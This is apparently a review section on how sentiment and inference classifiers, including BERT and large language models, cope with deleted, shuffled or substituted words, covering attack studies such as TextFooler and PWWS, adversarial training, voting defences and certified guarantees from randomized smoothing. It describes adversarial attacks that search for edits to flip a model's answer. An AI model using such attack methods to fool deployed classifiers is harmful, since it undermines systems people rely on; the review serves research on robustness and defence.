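GPT-5 had the best average score over all 17 kinds of change, at 3.6 (lower is better), compared with 6.5 for BERT and 8.0 for Claude 3.5. When warned that someone had altered the text, and how, GPT-5 had an average score on sentiment that was 0.2 points worse.

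### Deletion and shuffling in 2026

In the most recent study of deletion and reordering, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models with zero-shot prompts, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8-27B. They removed every word of one type, such as nouns, or shuffled single words or short chunks. They report that SST-2 "maintains most of its performance", much as it did for fine-tuned classifiers, but they give no SST-2 scores.

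A single summary of how the models handle deleted words leaves out what matters most for sentiment, which is the kind of word deleted. Removing the adjectives from "The acting is good, not bad" leaves nothing to judge, while removing the noun leaves a clear verdict. The summary can't show whether the models coped with both deletions, or whether they should have.

The detailed results concern natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used two datasets, MNLI and ANLI. The writers of ANLI tried to fool strong models, which left fewer giveaway words. The table shows how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

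R = 100 × (accuracy after the change − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

In each cell, the MNLI result comes first and the ANLI result second.

| Change | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-27B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nouns | 56 / 26 | 49 / 25 | 63 / 29 | 70 / 19 |
| No adjectives | 79 / 75 | 78 / 69 | 78 / 70 | 82 / 72 |
| Words shuffled | 46 / 26 | 42 / 21 | 46 / 15 | 52 / 2 |
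| Three-word chunks shuffled | 64 / 44 | 55 / 33 | 69 / 34 | 72 / 20 |

Keeping three-word chunks together helped every model, as it helped BERT and related models on SST-2. But results differed greatly between datasets, even though the task and instruction were the same. A good result on SST-2 may therefore depend as much on the dataset as on the models, and may not hold for longer reviews or five-star ratings.

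Memorization is another possible explanation, because SST has been public since 2013 and the models may have seen it in pretraining. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each SST-2 sentence, Qwen3.8-27B guessed the exact word only about 14% of the time, which gives no sign that it had memorized the sentences. On the inference datasets, they found no link between signs of exposure and resistance to the changes. They also wrote new inference questions that no model could have seen. When they removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on questions written in the style of MNLI than on questions without its giveaway words.

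#### When damaged text pushes a model towards one answer

Removing words can make a prompted model favour one label regardless of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the normal MNLI questions and 87% of those without nouns. Its raw answers kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing. The 49% in the table comes from a correction that subtracts each answer's average score over all the questions, then chooses the answer with the highest adjusted score.

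An invented example shows how the correction would work for sentiment. Suppose a model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" is 2 and 1 for two favourable reviews, and −1 and −2 for two unfavourable ones. If deleting words lowers all four differences by 1.5, they become 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −3.5. One favourable review falls below zero and gets the wrong label, although the model still ranks the reviews correctly. The new differences average −1.5, and subtracting that average from each restores the original values and corrects the label.

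The correction suits a balanced dataset such as SST-2. In the Amazon dataset used by Ouyang and colleagues, 90% of reviews were positive, so the correction would wrongly push many positive reviews towards another label. It also needs the model's answer scores, but some hosted models return only text.

#### Examples and reasoning

Damaged examples in the prompt don't seem to teach a model to handle damaged text. When the text it had to judge lacked nouns, OLMo 3 32B kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, whether the five MNLI examples in its prompt were normal or also lacked nouns.

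Reasoning might help more, but the evidence is limited. Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, kept 43% of its advantage on MNLI without nouns and 38% on ANLI. The gap between the two was much smaller than for the other models. However, Grok 4.7 answered only 400 questions per dataset, and its results are accuracies without the correction.

#### The missing comparison

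Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't test synonyms. Karanam and Bhargav did, but on a fine-tuned DistilBERT. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested large language models but didn't report whether the models' labels were correct. None of these experiments gives a 2026 language model's sentiment accuracy under synonym substitution, reordering or deletion, and none uses an attack that searches for edits that change the model's answer on a model newer than the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

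## Training classifiers to resist the changes

Most methods for making sentiment classifiers more robust target synonym substitution, and researchers rarely test them on reordered or deleted words. The few tests that exist suggest that training on one kind of change helps with the others to varying degrees. Some methods train a classifier to keep its answer when the text changes, while others train it to reject text that no longer makes sense.

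One simple approach is to add altered copies of the training texts and keep their old labels. *EDA* (2019) describes making each copy by replacing some words with random synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping pairs of words, or deleting words at random. The main aim was better accuracy with small training sets. The method assumes that the old label still fits the altered text, but a swap can turn "The acting is good, not bad" into "The acting is bad, not good", which the classifier would then learn to call positive.

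### TraceNet

Zhao and Ma built TraceNet on the idea that a few key words usually determine a review's sentiment. A pretrained network such as XLNet first turns each word into an embedding. TraceNet then adds three layers, each with an encoder that summarizes the review and a locator that gives every word a weight.

Let cᵢ be the embedding of word i after a learned transformation, and lᵢ the word's weight from the previous layer. The encoder adds up the weighted embeddings to get q = Σ lᵢcᵢ, compares q with every word, and turns the results into attention weights aᵢ. The summary is h = Σ aᵢcᵢ. The locator then gives each word a score according to how well its embedding matches h, and converts the scores into new weights:

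l = sparsemax(s × scores),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that grows from layer to layer. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1. Softmax, by contrast, never gives a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "thrilling", 1.2 for "performances" and 0.4 for "the". In an early layer with s = 0.3, the weights would be about 0.57, 0.33 and 0.09. In a later layer with s = 0.9, they would be 0.86, 0.14 and 0. The network can therefore spread weight over many words at first and concentrate it on fewer words later. Neighbouring layers share one of their transformations to keep the representation from changing abruptly. TraceNet computes the label from the average of the three summaries.

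During training, TraceNet also masks some of the words it gives the most weight. When it masks a text, it sets each word's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the word's weight, so at the last set of weights it would mask "thrilling" 86% of the time. This should train the network not to depend on a single word. TraceNet does not mask words during testing.

The table shows how many points more accurate TraceNet was than XLNet on the same altered SST-5 sentences. Zhao and Ma trained both networks on unaltered text.

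| Change to the test sentences | Gain without masking | Gain with masking |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0.35 |
| Nearest neighbours by embedding | −0.18 | 0.81 |
| Words of similar sentiment | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| Deleting a third of the words | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Shuffling | 1.92 | 2.25 |
| Reversing | 1.32 | 1.72 |

The benefit extends to all three kinds of change, but it is small. A gain of 2.25 points is about 50 of the 2,210 test sentences, and TraceNet still lost 11.6 points when words were shuffled, compared with 13.5 for XLNet.

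TraceNet achieves most of its gain under shuffling and deletion without masking. It scored 43.61% on shuffled sentences and 43.19% on those with deleted words, and masking added only 0.33 and 0.54 points. Masking added more when similar words replaced the originals (0.99 and 0.88 points), which is surprising because masking resembles deletion.

The gain under shuffling may occur because TraceNet's added layers ignore word order. They compute sums over all the words, so order can affect the answer only through XLNet's embeddings. If so, a much simpler network that averages XLNet's embeddings might do as well. Zhao and Ma didn't test one, so it isn't clear that finding the key words causes the gain.

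The attack test also used only one source of embeddings, XLNet, and one dataset. The gains under shuffling and deletion are reported to be statistically significant, but each average comes from ten runs with different random alterations, so their significance doesn't show that the gains would recur on other reviews. According to a footnote in the paper, TraceNet isn't obviously more robust than RoBERTa, so the case for TraceNet is weak for someone who can use RoBERTa.

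### Training on attacks

Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is still learning and adds the successful attacks to the training data. This is slow when each attack needs hundreds of queries. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, introduced a cheaper version called A2T ("attacking to training"), which minimizes

L(x, y) + L(x′, y),

where L is the classifier's loss, x a training text, y its label and x′ the altered text. The classifier first trains on the normal texts for one pass. Before each of three further passes, the program attacks training texts until it has enough successful examples to equal 20% of the training set. It then trains on these together with the originals.

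The attack resembles TextFooler and uses the same counter-fitted embeddings, but it uses gradients to rank all the words at once, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting one at a time. It also checks meaning with DistilBERT, which needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

Yoo and Qi then attacked the trained classifiers with A2T's own attack and four others. One of these, PSO, takes its replacement words from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, so lower rates are better. The MR sentences come from the film-review site Rotten Tomatoes.

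| Attack | IMDB, normal training | IMDB, A2T | MR, normal training | MR, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

On IMDB, the training helped against every attack, including those that get their replacements from other sources. On MR, it helped much less, and the differences for TextFooler, BAE and PWWS are small enough to be due to chance. MR's smaller training set (8,500 texts compared with IMDB's 20,000) can't fully explain this, because TextFooler's success rate rose slightly on Yelp, which had 30,000. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 85.40% to 85.61% on MR.

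Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews that had fooled the normally trained BERT after TextFooler altered them. It labelled 93.96% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained BERT directly, it succeeded 66.0% of the time. The first test is much easier. Jin and colleagues found that attacks designed for one classifier usually failed against others, even though those had no special training.

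All five attacks replace words, so they don't show whether A2T helps with reordering or deletion. Yoo and Qi ran a test for another purpose that gives a hint about deletion. They deleted up to ten of the words that mattered most to a classifier's answer and measured how far its confidence fell. The average fall on IMDB was larger after A2T training, at 10.74 compared with 7.78. They interpret the larger fall as a sign that the classifier's decisions are easier to explain. It also means the classifier became more sensitive to losing those words, which may be appropriate if they expressed the review's verdict.

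### Voting on altered copies

A defence can also work at test time without retraining the classifier. Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, split each review into sentences and made seven copies of each sentence. In each copy they made five random corrections, each of which checked the spelling of a randomly chosen word, replaced it with a random WordNet synonym, or dropped it. The classifier labels each copy separately, and the review gets the majority label across all copies of all its sentences, so a ten-sentence review gets 70 votes.

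A faster version picks a sentence at random, makes one correction, and repeats this until it has 41 copies. The table shows accuracy on IMDB reviews, where the original accuracy was 80%. DeepWordBug changes characters, TextBugger changes characters or words, and the other attacks replace words.

| Attack | No defence | Seven copies per sentence | 41 copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 83.2% | 80.2% |
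| PWWS | 0% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| BAE | 33% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| FasterGeneticAlgorithm | 44% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Kuleshov | 0% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TextBugger | 6% | 79.2% | 77.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 34% | 76.6% | 76.8% |

The vote may not be the reason for these apparently excellent results. Swenor and Kalita created the altered reviews by attacking a BERT classifier fine-tuned on IMDB, then ran the defence with a ready-made sentiment program from the Hugging Face software library. That program was 80% accurate, well below the 91% to 94% that BERT reached on IMDB in other experiments, so it was probably not the classifier they had attacked. If so, it might have labelled most of the altered reviews correctly without any corrections. Running it on those reviews without the vote would test this.

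The tuning results are also odd. Against BAE, seven copies per sentence with five corrections each gave 79% accuracy, but ten copies with the same number of corrections gave 50%, even though extra copies should make a majority vote more stable. Each attack covered at most 100 reviews and targeted the classifier without the defence. An attacker who knew about the vote could search for changes that survive it.

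Swenor and Kalita didn't test reordering or word deletion as attacks. None of the random corrections can restore the order of words within a sentence. But moving whole sentences should make almost no difference to the first version, because it labels each sentence separately and counts the votes. A sentence of plot summary therefore counts as much as the sentence that gives the verdict. Randomized smoothing uses a similar vote, but the vote is designed so that one can prove how much the text can change without changing the answer.

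### Training a classifier to refuse

Forced invalidation gives the classifier an extra label, "invalid", for text whose words are in the wrong order. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* creates one shuffled text for every normal training text. A third of the shuffled texts have single words reordered, a third have two-word chunks reordered, and a third have three-word chunks reordered. The classifier trains on the normal and shuffled texts together and learns to label the shuffled ones "invalid".

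On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, a BERT classifier trained this way rejected 97.9% of sentences with single words shuffled and 92.7% of those with three-word chunks shuffled. It also wrongly rejected 2.3% of normal sentences. Without this training, BERT accepted 185 of 967 sentences with three-word chunks shuffled as grammatical. On natural language inference, rejection rates for shuffled text ranged from about 94% to 100%, and no more than 1.4% of normal examples were rejected.

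The training also helped with some fluent sentences whose word order matters. The HANS test includes pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. When the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first, BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. That is still poor, but it suggests that learning to reject scrambled text can teach a classifier something about meaningful changes in order. It might therefore help a classifier tell "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", but the experiments didn't include sentiment.

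The explicit "invalid" label seems to matter. The researchers also trained BERT to tell shuffled sentences from normal ones, then fine-tuned it to answer questions without an "invalid" option. This did not make it more sensitive to word order. Pham and colleagues had more success with a similar preliminary task, though their classifiers still kept most of their answers when words were shuffled.

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of getting RoBERTa to reject damaged text on the sentiment dataset SST-2. They trained it on shuffled sentences and several other kinds of damaged text, including sentences without the half of their tokens that mattered least to the classifier.

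| Method | Accuracy on normal SST-2 sentences | Damaged sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting answers with low confidence | 90.37% | 35.79% |
| The same, after training for low confidence on damaged text | 92.66% | 95.41% |
| Adding an "invalid" label | 92.78% | 96.35% |

The classifier's original accuracy was 94.04%, so the additional label lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points. A confidence threshold on its own works badly because RoBERTa's confidence is nearly as high for damaged sentences as for normal ones.

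### Keeping the answer or refusing

TraceNet scores higher when it gives a shuffled review its original label, while a classifier that rejected every shuffled review, which is the goal of forced invalidation, would score 0% on the same test. Accuracy on the original labels therefore can't show which approach is better.

A sentiment classifier should keep its answer as long as readers can still tell what the reviewer thought. "Film the good very is" has only one plausible reading, and a company that wants to know what customers thought of a film gains nothing by discarding the review. The same applies to reviews by people who are still learning English and to notes that leave out small words.

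Refusal is better when the words support opposite verdicts, as with a random jumble of "good", "bad" and "not". It also suits a filter for abusive or fraudulent reviews, where scrambled text may be an attempt to avoid detection and a person can check what the classifier rejects. But when reordering produces a fluent sentence such as "The acting is bad, not good", the classifier should change its answer to negative rather than refuse or keep its original answer.

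Forced invalidation in its present form would reject too much for most sentiment uses, because it labels a training text invalid whenever shuffling changes the word order. Shuffling three-word chunks of "The acting is good, not bad" can produce only one new order, "good, not bad the acting is", which most readers would still understand as praise. In a version designed for sentiment, people could label the shuffled training texts, and only those whose sentiment they couldn't agree on would be labeled invalid.

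Deletion raises the same problem, because the shortened sentences that Gupta and colleagues trained their classifier to reject may still contain a word such as "thrilling".

### Training on one change and testing on another

Gupta and colleagues also trained each classifier to reject one kind of damage and tested it on the others. The experiment used pairs of texts, not reviews, because some tests involved copying one text into another. The replacements were random words, not synonyms. The table shows the share of damaged texts that each classifier rejected.

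| Trained to reject | Shuffled | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled texts | 99.6% | 32.9% | 49.5% |
| Texts with words deleted | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.9% |
| Texts with words replaced | 49.2% | 19.3% | 99.1% |

Training on deletion carried over almost completely to shuffling, but the reverse transfer was poor. Deleting half of a text's tokens brings together words that don't belong side by side, and a classifier that learns to detect these mismatches would probably detect them in shuffled text too. Shuffled text has far more of them, so training on it may not teach a classifier to detect the smaller number that deletion creates. The deletion-trained classifier might also reject more texts of every kind, which the results can't rule out because they don't include how many normal texts it rejected.

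Training on deletion seems to help less with reordering when the aim is to keep the model's answer unchanged. *DialAug* (2022), which tested models that handle conversations, reports that training on one kind of noise generalized poorly to another, for example from deletion to reordering. A method that mixed different versions of a conversation did as well as or better than training on the specific change. This would make sense if different kinds of damage share some signs, but a model has to learn separately what survives each kind.

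### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still concentrates on substitution. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) cover only substitution. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) also tests other random noise, but its clearest results concern substitution. When synonyms or related medical concepts replaced at least half of the eligible words, models trained with masking lost less performance than those with adversarial training alone.

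Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, trained one small network on synonym substitution, word deletion and masking together. The network takes a sentence embedding from BERT, whose weights stay fixed, and compresses it from 768 numbers to 128. Training moves the embeddings of a sentence and its altered copy closer together and those of different sentences further apart. It also teaches the network to reconstruct BERT's embedding of the original sentence from that of the altered copy.

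With 30% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs changed, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings was 0.956 for synonyms, 0.932 for masking and 0.918 for deletion. At 90%, it fell to 0.848, 0.775 and 0.729, respectively. Heydari and colleagues report that their embeddings stayed more stable than those of the original BERT, especially under heavy changes. But they didn't test reordering or measure accuracy on any classification task.

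Stable embeddings could even harm a sentiment classifier. The training altered 70% of the eligible words, so it would often delete "good" from a favourable review or replace it with a synonym in the wrong sense. Making the embeddings of the original and altered reviews more similar would then reduce the network's sensitivity to differences that affect the label, and a classifier built on it would be undersensitive.

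Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested most directly whether training against one kind of attack protects against another. Their models score texts for relevance to a search query or for the quality of a chatbot's answer. The attacks replaced words, inserted unrelated sentences, or made simple edits such as deleting, duplicating or swapping words. Training against one kind of attack often didn't protect against the others. Combining training methods gave stronger protection, sometimes even stronger than a single method gave against the attack it targeted.

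Tamber and colleagues group word deletion and word swaps with typing errors, so their results don't show the effect of each separately. Their training also penalizes an altered text only if its score rises, which makes sense for search spam, where the attacker wants a higher ranking. A sentiment classifier has to resist errors in both directions, and sometimes its score should rise, as when a complaint is deleted from a mixed review. They let each word-level attack test 256 versions of a text per step for up to 512 steps, and they warn that models can seem more robust than they are when the attacker is allowed fewer attempts.

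## Proven guarantees for each kind of change

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter a classifier's answer to a given text. The size of that set is called the certified radius. For a typical IMDB review in one 2024 experiment, the set contained at least 300 trillion texts, too many to test one by one. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search, with its own replacement words and limit on attempts, found nothing.

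A certificate guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same under every change in a given set, but that label may be wrong. A program that labels every review positive has an unlimited certified radius, because no change to the text alters its answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which the label is both correct and certified. The guarantee also covers any changes in the set that reverse the review's verdict, even though the label should then change.

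### Voting on noisy copies

Most recent certificates for text come from randomized smoothing. Like Swenor and Kalita's defence, it takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a text. But it draws the alterations from a known probability distribution, so one can calculate how far a change to the text could shift the votes.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the copies of a review positive and 10% negative. If a change to the review affects at most 30% of the copies, "positive" still has at least 60% of the votes, so the overall label stays the same. To flip it, the change would have to affect at least 40% of the copies. This argument relies only on the vote shares, not on how the classifier works, so it applies to BERT as well as to a small network.

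The program has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Zhang and colleagues' framework, Text-CRS, used 100 copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share, with at least 99.9% confidence. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong for any one text. They also trained the classifier on noisy texts, since it has to classify them.

### Guarantees for substitution

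The first guarantees covered only substitution. In 2019, Jia and colleagues were among the first to apply interval bound propagation to synonyms, and Welbl and colleagues later used the same method for deletion. For synonyms, the method starts with ranges that cover the embeddings of each word's synonyms and uses them to calculate a range of possible scores for each label. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of those synonyms can change the prediction.

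The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method works poorly on networks as large as BERT. Training a network to keep them narrow also reduces its accuracy. In *S-GBT*'s comparison, accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 89.7% to 81.7% for a CNN and from 89.1% to 77.6% for a BiLSTM.

SAFER, published by Ye, Gong and Liu in 2020, applies randomized smoothing to synonym substitution, so it isn't limited by the size of the network. It replaces words at random with their synonyms, choosing each synonym of a word with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues object that "excellent" should replace "good" more often than "admirable" does, because it is a closer match.

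Their noise therefore ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and makes each one less likely than the one before, by a factor of e^(−ε). A change's size is the sum of the ranks of all the replacements. Using a word's closest synonym adds 1, and using its fourth-closest adds 4. If p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's, the certified radius is the larger of

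ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε) and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/ε.

With ε = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the first expression gives 11.0 and the second 16.1, so the radius is about 16 ranks. That radius would allow 16 words to change to their closest synonyms, or four words to their fourth-closest.

The second expression follows because a change of total rank d makes any particular noisy copy at most e^(εd) times as likely as before. The negative share must grow fivefold to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and with ε = 0.1, e^(εd) reaches 5 when d is 16.1.

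An ε of 0.1 corresponds to the lowest noise level in the experiments, which uses 50 candidates per word. With 250 candidates, ε is 0.02, and the same vote would give a radius of about 80. But heavier noise makes the copies harder to classify, so the votes are usually less one-sided.

The proof assumes that a word and its replacement share one ranked list. But when an attacker changes "good" to "excellent", the classifier receives only "excellent" and would draw its noise from that word's own neighbours. These may not be the neighbours of "good" shifted by one place, so the radius in ranks is an idealization.

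Zhang and colleagues report that their method beats SAFER and CISS, which combines interval bounds with smoothing, in all settings, but their results contain two exceptions. SAFER scored higher for an LSTM on Amazon reviews at the lowest noise level (82.8% compared with 82.6%), and CISS scored higher for BERT on IMDB at the highest noise level (84.0% compared with 78.8%). Their method did better in the other 25 comparisons.

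#### Limiting slope and curvature

Work on substitution continued in 2026 with *S-GBT*, which uses calculus instead of voting. Let F be one of the network's outputs and δ_j the change that a substitution makes to the j-th number in the input. Then

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|.

M_j is an upper limit on how steeply the output changes with that input, and T_jk is an upper limit on how quickly that steepness changes. An earlier method, GBM, penalizes large values of M during training, and S-GBT penalizes large values of T as well. The paper derives these limits for LSTMs and CNNs, but not for transformers.

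*S-GBT* claims gains in "certified robust accuracy" in its abstract, but its published results cover three search-based attacks and don't measure how many reviews the bound certifies. Under the PWWS attack on IMDB, 86.1% of the BiLSTM's correct answers stayed correct with S-GBT, compared with 76.8% with GBM. For the CNN, the figures were 80.3% and 76.3%.

The CNN's apparent gain disappears when we count its errors on unaltered reviews. S-GBT lowered the CNN's accuracy on those reviews to 79.4%, while GBM kept it at 90.2%. If both methods' scores follow the paper's definition, we can multiply them by these accuracies to get the share of all reviews classified correctly under attack, which is 64% with S-GBT and 69% with GBM. By the same calculation, the BiLSTM does better with S-GBT, at 76% compared with 69% for GBM.

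### Guarantees for reordering

For reordering, Zhang and colleagues divide the words of a text into random groups and shuffle the words within each group. The certified radius is

λ(p_A − p_B),

where λ sets the strength of the shuffling and the radius limits the total displacement of the words. For an 18-word sentence, the strongest setting has λ = 9. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 positions. Swapping two neighbouring words has a displacement of 2, so this is enough for three separate swaps but not four. Reversing the sentence has a displacement of 162. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only 9.

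The proof behind this formula treats each word's new position as an independent random draw. In a real shuffle, two words can't land in the same place, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to shuffling within groups.

A much stronger guarantee holds when the noise shuffles the whole text and every order is equally likely. Shuffling a text of n words produces each of the n! possible orders with probability 1/n!. The same is true of any reordering of that text, because exactly one rearrangement turns it into each possible order. Both versions therefore have the same noisy copies with the same probabilities, so their vote shares are identical and the smoothed classifier assigns them the same label. The estimated shares can still differ slightly by chance, which matters only when the vote is nearly tied.

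Zhang and colleagues use this fact in an appendix to combine reordering with other changes, but their reordering formula doesn't use it. At the strongest setting, the true radius is unlimited, so 7.2 is far too low.

The drawback is that the classifier can no longer distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good". These three words have six possible orders. Suppose the underlying classifier correctly labels "good, not bad" and "not bad, good" positive, and "bad, not good" and "not good, bad" negative. The vote then depends on the two remaining orders, "good bad not" and "bad good not", neither of which has a clear meaning. Both original phrases get whichever label wins, so one of them is mislabeled.

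This loss barely affects ordinary test scores. With the whole text shuffled, BERT classified 91.99% of IMDB reviews and 94.30% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 91.52% and 94.35% for the undefended version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect to BERT's attention mechanism. But their LSTM lost almost nothing on IMDB either (86.11% compared with 86.17%), so the task is a likelier explanation. Long reviews contain many clues that don't depend on word order. On the short sentences of SST-2, Hessel and Schofield found a loss of about 6 points.

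### The printed deletion formula

Text-CRS represents a deletion as two steps. The deleted word becomes a blank, and the blank moves to the end of the text. The noise blanks each word with probability p and shuffles the whole text. The paper gives the number of deletions that the guarantee covers as the largest δ for which

C(z, δ) ≤ p_A/p_B,

where C(z, δ) is the number of ways to choose δ items from z, and z is the largest number for which

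C(n, z)pᶻ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶻ ≤ p_B.

This formula can't be right as printed. Suppose an 18-word sentence has p = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. At z = 18, the second expression is 0.5¹⁸, or about 0.000004, which is below 0.1, so z is 18. The number of ways to choose δ items from 18 rises with δ at first, but falls back to 1 when δ is 18, which is below p_A/p_B = 9. The formula would therefore guarantee a positive answer even after all 18 words were deleted.

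The intended δ may be the last one before the condition first fails, which would fit the paper's remark that the radius is larger for shorter texts. But C(18, 1) is already 18, which is more than 9, so the guarantee in this example would cover no deletions.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, that Text-CRS can't guarantee resistance to even one arbitrary deletion in a text of more than two words. For example, deleting the first of 18 words moves the other 17 forward one position each and the blank back 17, a total displacement of 34. The guarantee also requires the displacement to stay within the reordering radius, which they take to be at most the number of words, here 18.

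That follows from the printed reordering radius, but the noise for deletion shuffles the whole text, so word order is irrelevant and the displacement shouldn't matter. The deletion formula still contains an error, though a simpler argument can replace it.

### Guarantees from random deletion

The simpler argument comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced a smoothing method that deletes words at random. Its guarantee uses edit distance, which for a review counts changes to whole words rather than letters. *RS-Del* designed the method for two labels and applied it only to detecting malware. *CERT-ED* extends it to any number of labels and to ordinary text.

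Each noisy copy omits every word with probability p and keeps the rest in order. Suppose an attacker replaces s words of a review. With probability pˢ, the noise deletes all s of those words, and then what remains is the same for the original and the altered version. The vote shares of the two versions can therefore differ by at most 1 − pˢ. The answer can't flip as long as

1 − pˢ ≤ (p_A − p_B)/2.

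With p = 0.9 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, pˢ must be at least 0.6. Since 0.9⁴ is 0.656 and 0.9⁵ is 0.590, the guarantee covers any four replacements, whether or not the new words are synonyms. The limit is the same for edits of mixed kinds. This is why noise that only deletes words can also protect against insertions and replacements.

For deletion alone, the guarantee is stronger. If the program counts the votes on the full review and someone then removes k words, the answer is safe as long as

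pᵏ ≥ 1 − (p_A − p_B).

In the example, pᵏ must be at least 0.2, which allows 15 deletions. If the program has only the shortened review, the guarantee must show that restoring the missing words would not change the answer. This requires pᵏ ≥ 1/(1 + p_A − p_B), which allows only five deletions. Huang and colleagues start from the altered text, so they list the formula that gives five under deletions and the one that gives 15 under insertions.

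The same reasoning applies to the noise in Text-CRS, which blanks 30%, 50% or 70% of the words and then shuffles them. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, these rates would guarantee that the answer stays the same after one, two or four deletions, respectively.

### Certified accuracies in Text-CRS

Zhang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 texts from each dataset. These are the results for BERT at the lowest, middle and highest noise levels:

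| Change | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 89.6% / 83.6% / 78.8% | 93.6% / 90.2% / 87.6% |
| Reordering | 92.2% / 92.4% / 91.8% | 94.8% / 93.6% / 93.8% |
| Deletion | 91.4% / 90.2% / 89.2% | 93.8% / 91.8% / 88.6% |

The paper sets no minimum radius for these figures. It counts a text if the answer is correct and the lower limit on the winning share is above 50%, which puts the radius above zero. Under the paper's own formulas, some of these certificates may therefore not cover even one change. With a winning share of 51% and λ = 9, the reordering radius is 0.18 positions, but the smallest possible reordering moves words by a total of 2. With the same share and ε = 0.1, the substitution radius is 0.2 ranks, which is too small to cover replacing one word with its closest synonym.

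The table therefore reflects the smoothed classifiers' ordinary accuracy more than how much change they withstand. It does show that the noise lowers BERT's accuracy only slightly, except when the substitution noise is heavy. The faulty deletion formula doesn't affect the deletion row, since any winning share above 50% is enough.

Separate graphs show certified accuracy at larger radii, where it falls gradually and then drops suddenly to zero. Those results can't rank the three changes either, because the radius is measured in synonym ranks for substitution, positions for reordering and words for deletion. A radius of 16 ranks can't be usefully compared with one of 7.2 positions. The high scores for reordering also don't establish that BERT resists reordering best, since each row uses different noise as well.

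Zhang and colleagues also tested their smoothed classifiers on altered texts that had fooled the undefended ones. On IMDB, the smoothed BERT correctly labelled 84.4% of the texts from TextFooler, 83.0% of the reordered texts and 82.8% of the shortened ones. On Amazon, it correctly labelled 90.8%, 84.6% and 82.0%, respectively.

Each of those scores comes from a classifier with noise suited to the attack. A defender may not know which attack to expect, so BERT was also tested with only the noise designed for insertion, which shuffles the text and adds random numbers to the embeddings. It scored 81.4%, 87.0% and 77.4% on the same three kinds of IMDB text. These results are useful, but none of the attacks searched for changes that would fool the smoothed classifiers themselves.

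### How much deletion a review can survive

Huang and colleagues tested random deletion on IMDB with RoBERTa, which was 93.5% accurate without smoothing. They fine-tuned a separate classifier for each deletion rate. The radius in the table is the median over the test reviews and is counted in words inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Share of words deleted | Words left in an average review | Accuracy | Median radius |
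|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 | 94.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 46 | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 23 | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 12 | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 68.0% | 6 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, each vote depends on about 23 words, yet the combined answer is right 88% of the time. This is good evidence that long reviews express their sentiment in more than one place. But the guarantee covers only two edited words in a typical 231-word review. Extending it to more edits lowers accuracy a lot, and at a deletion rate of 99% the classifier is not much better than guessing.

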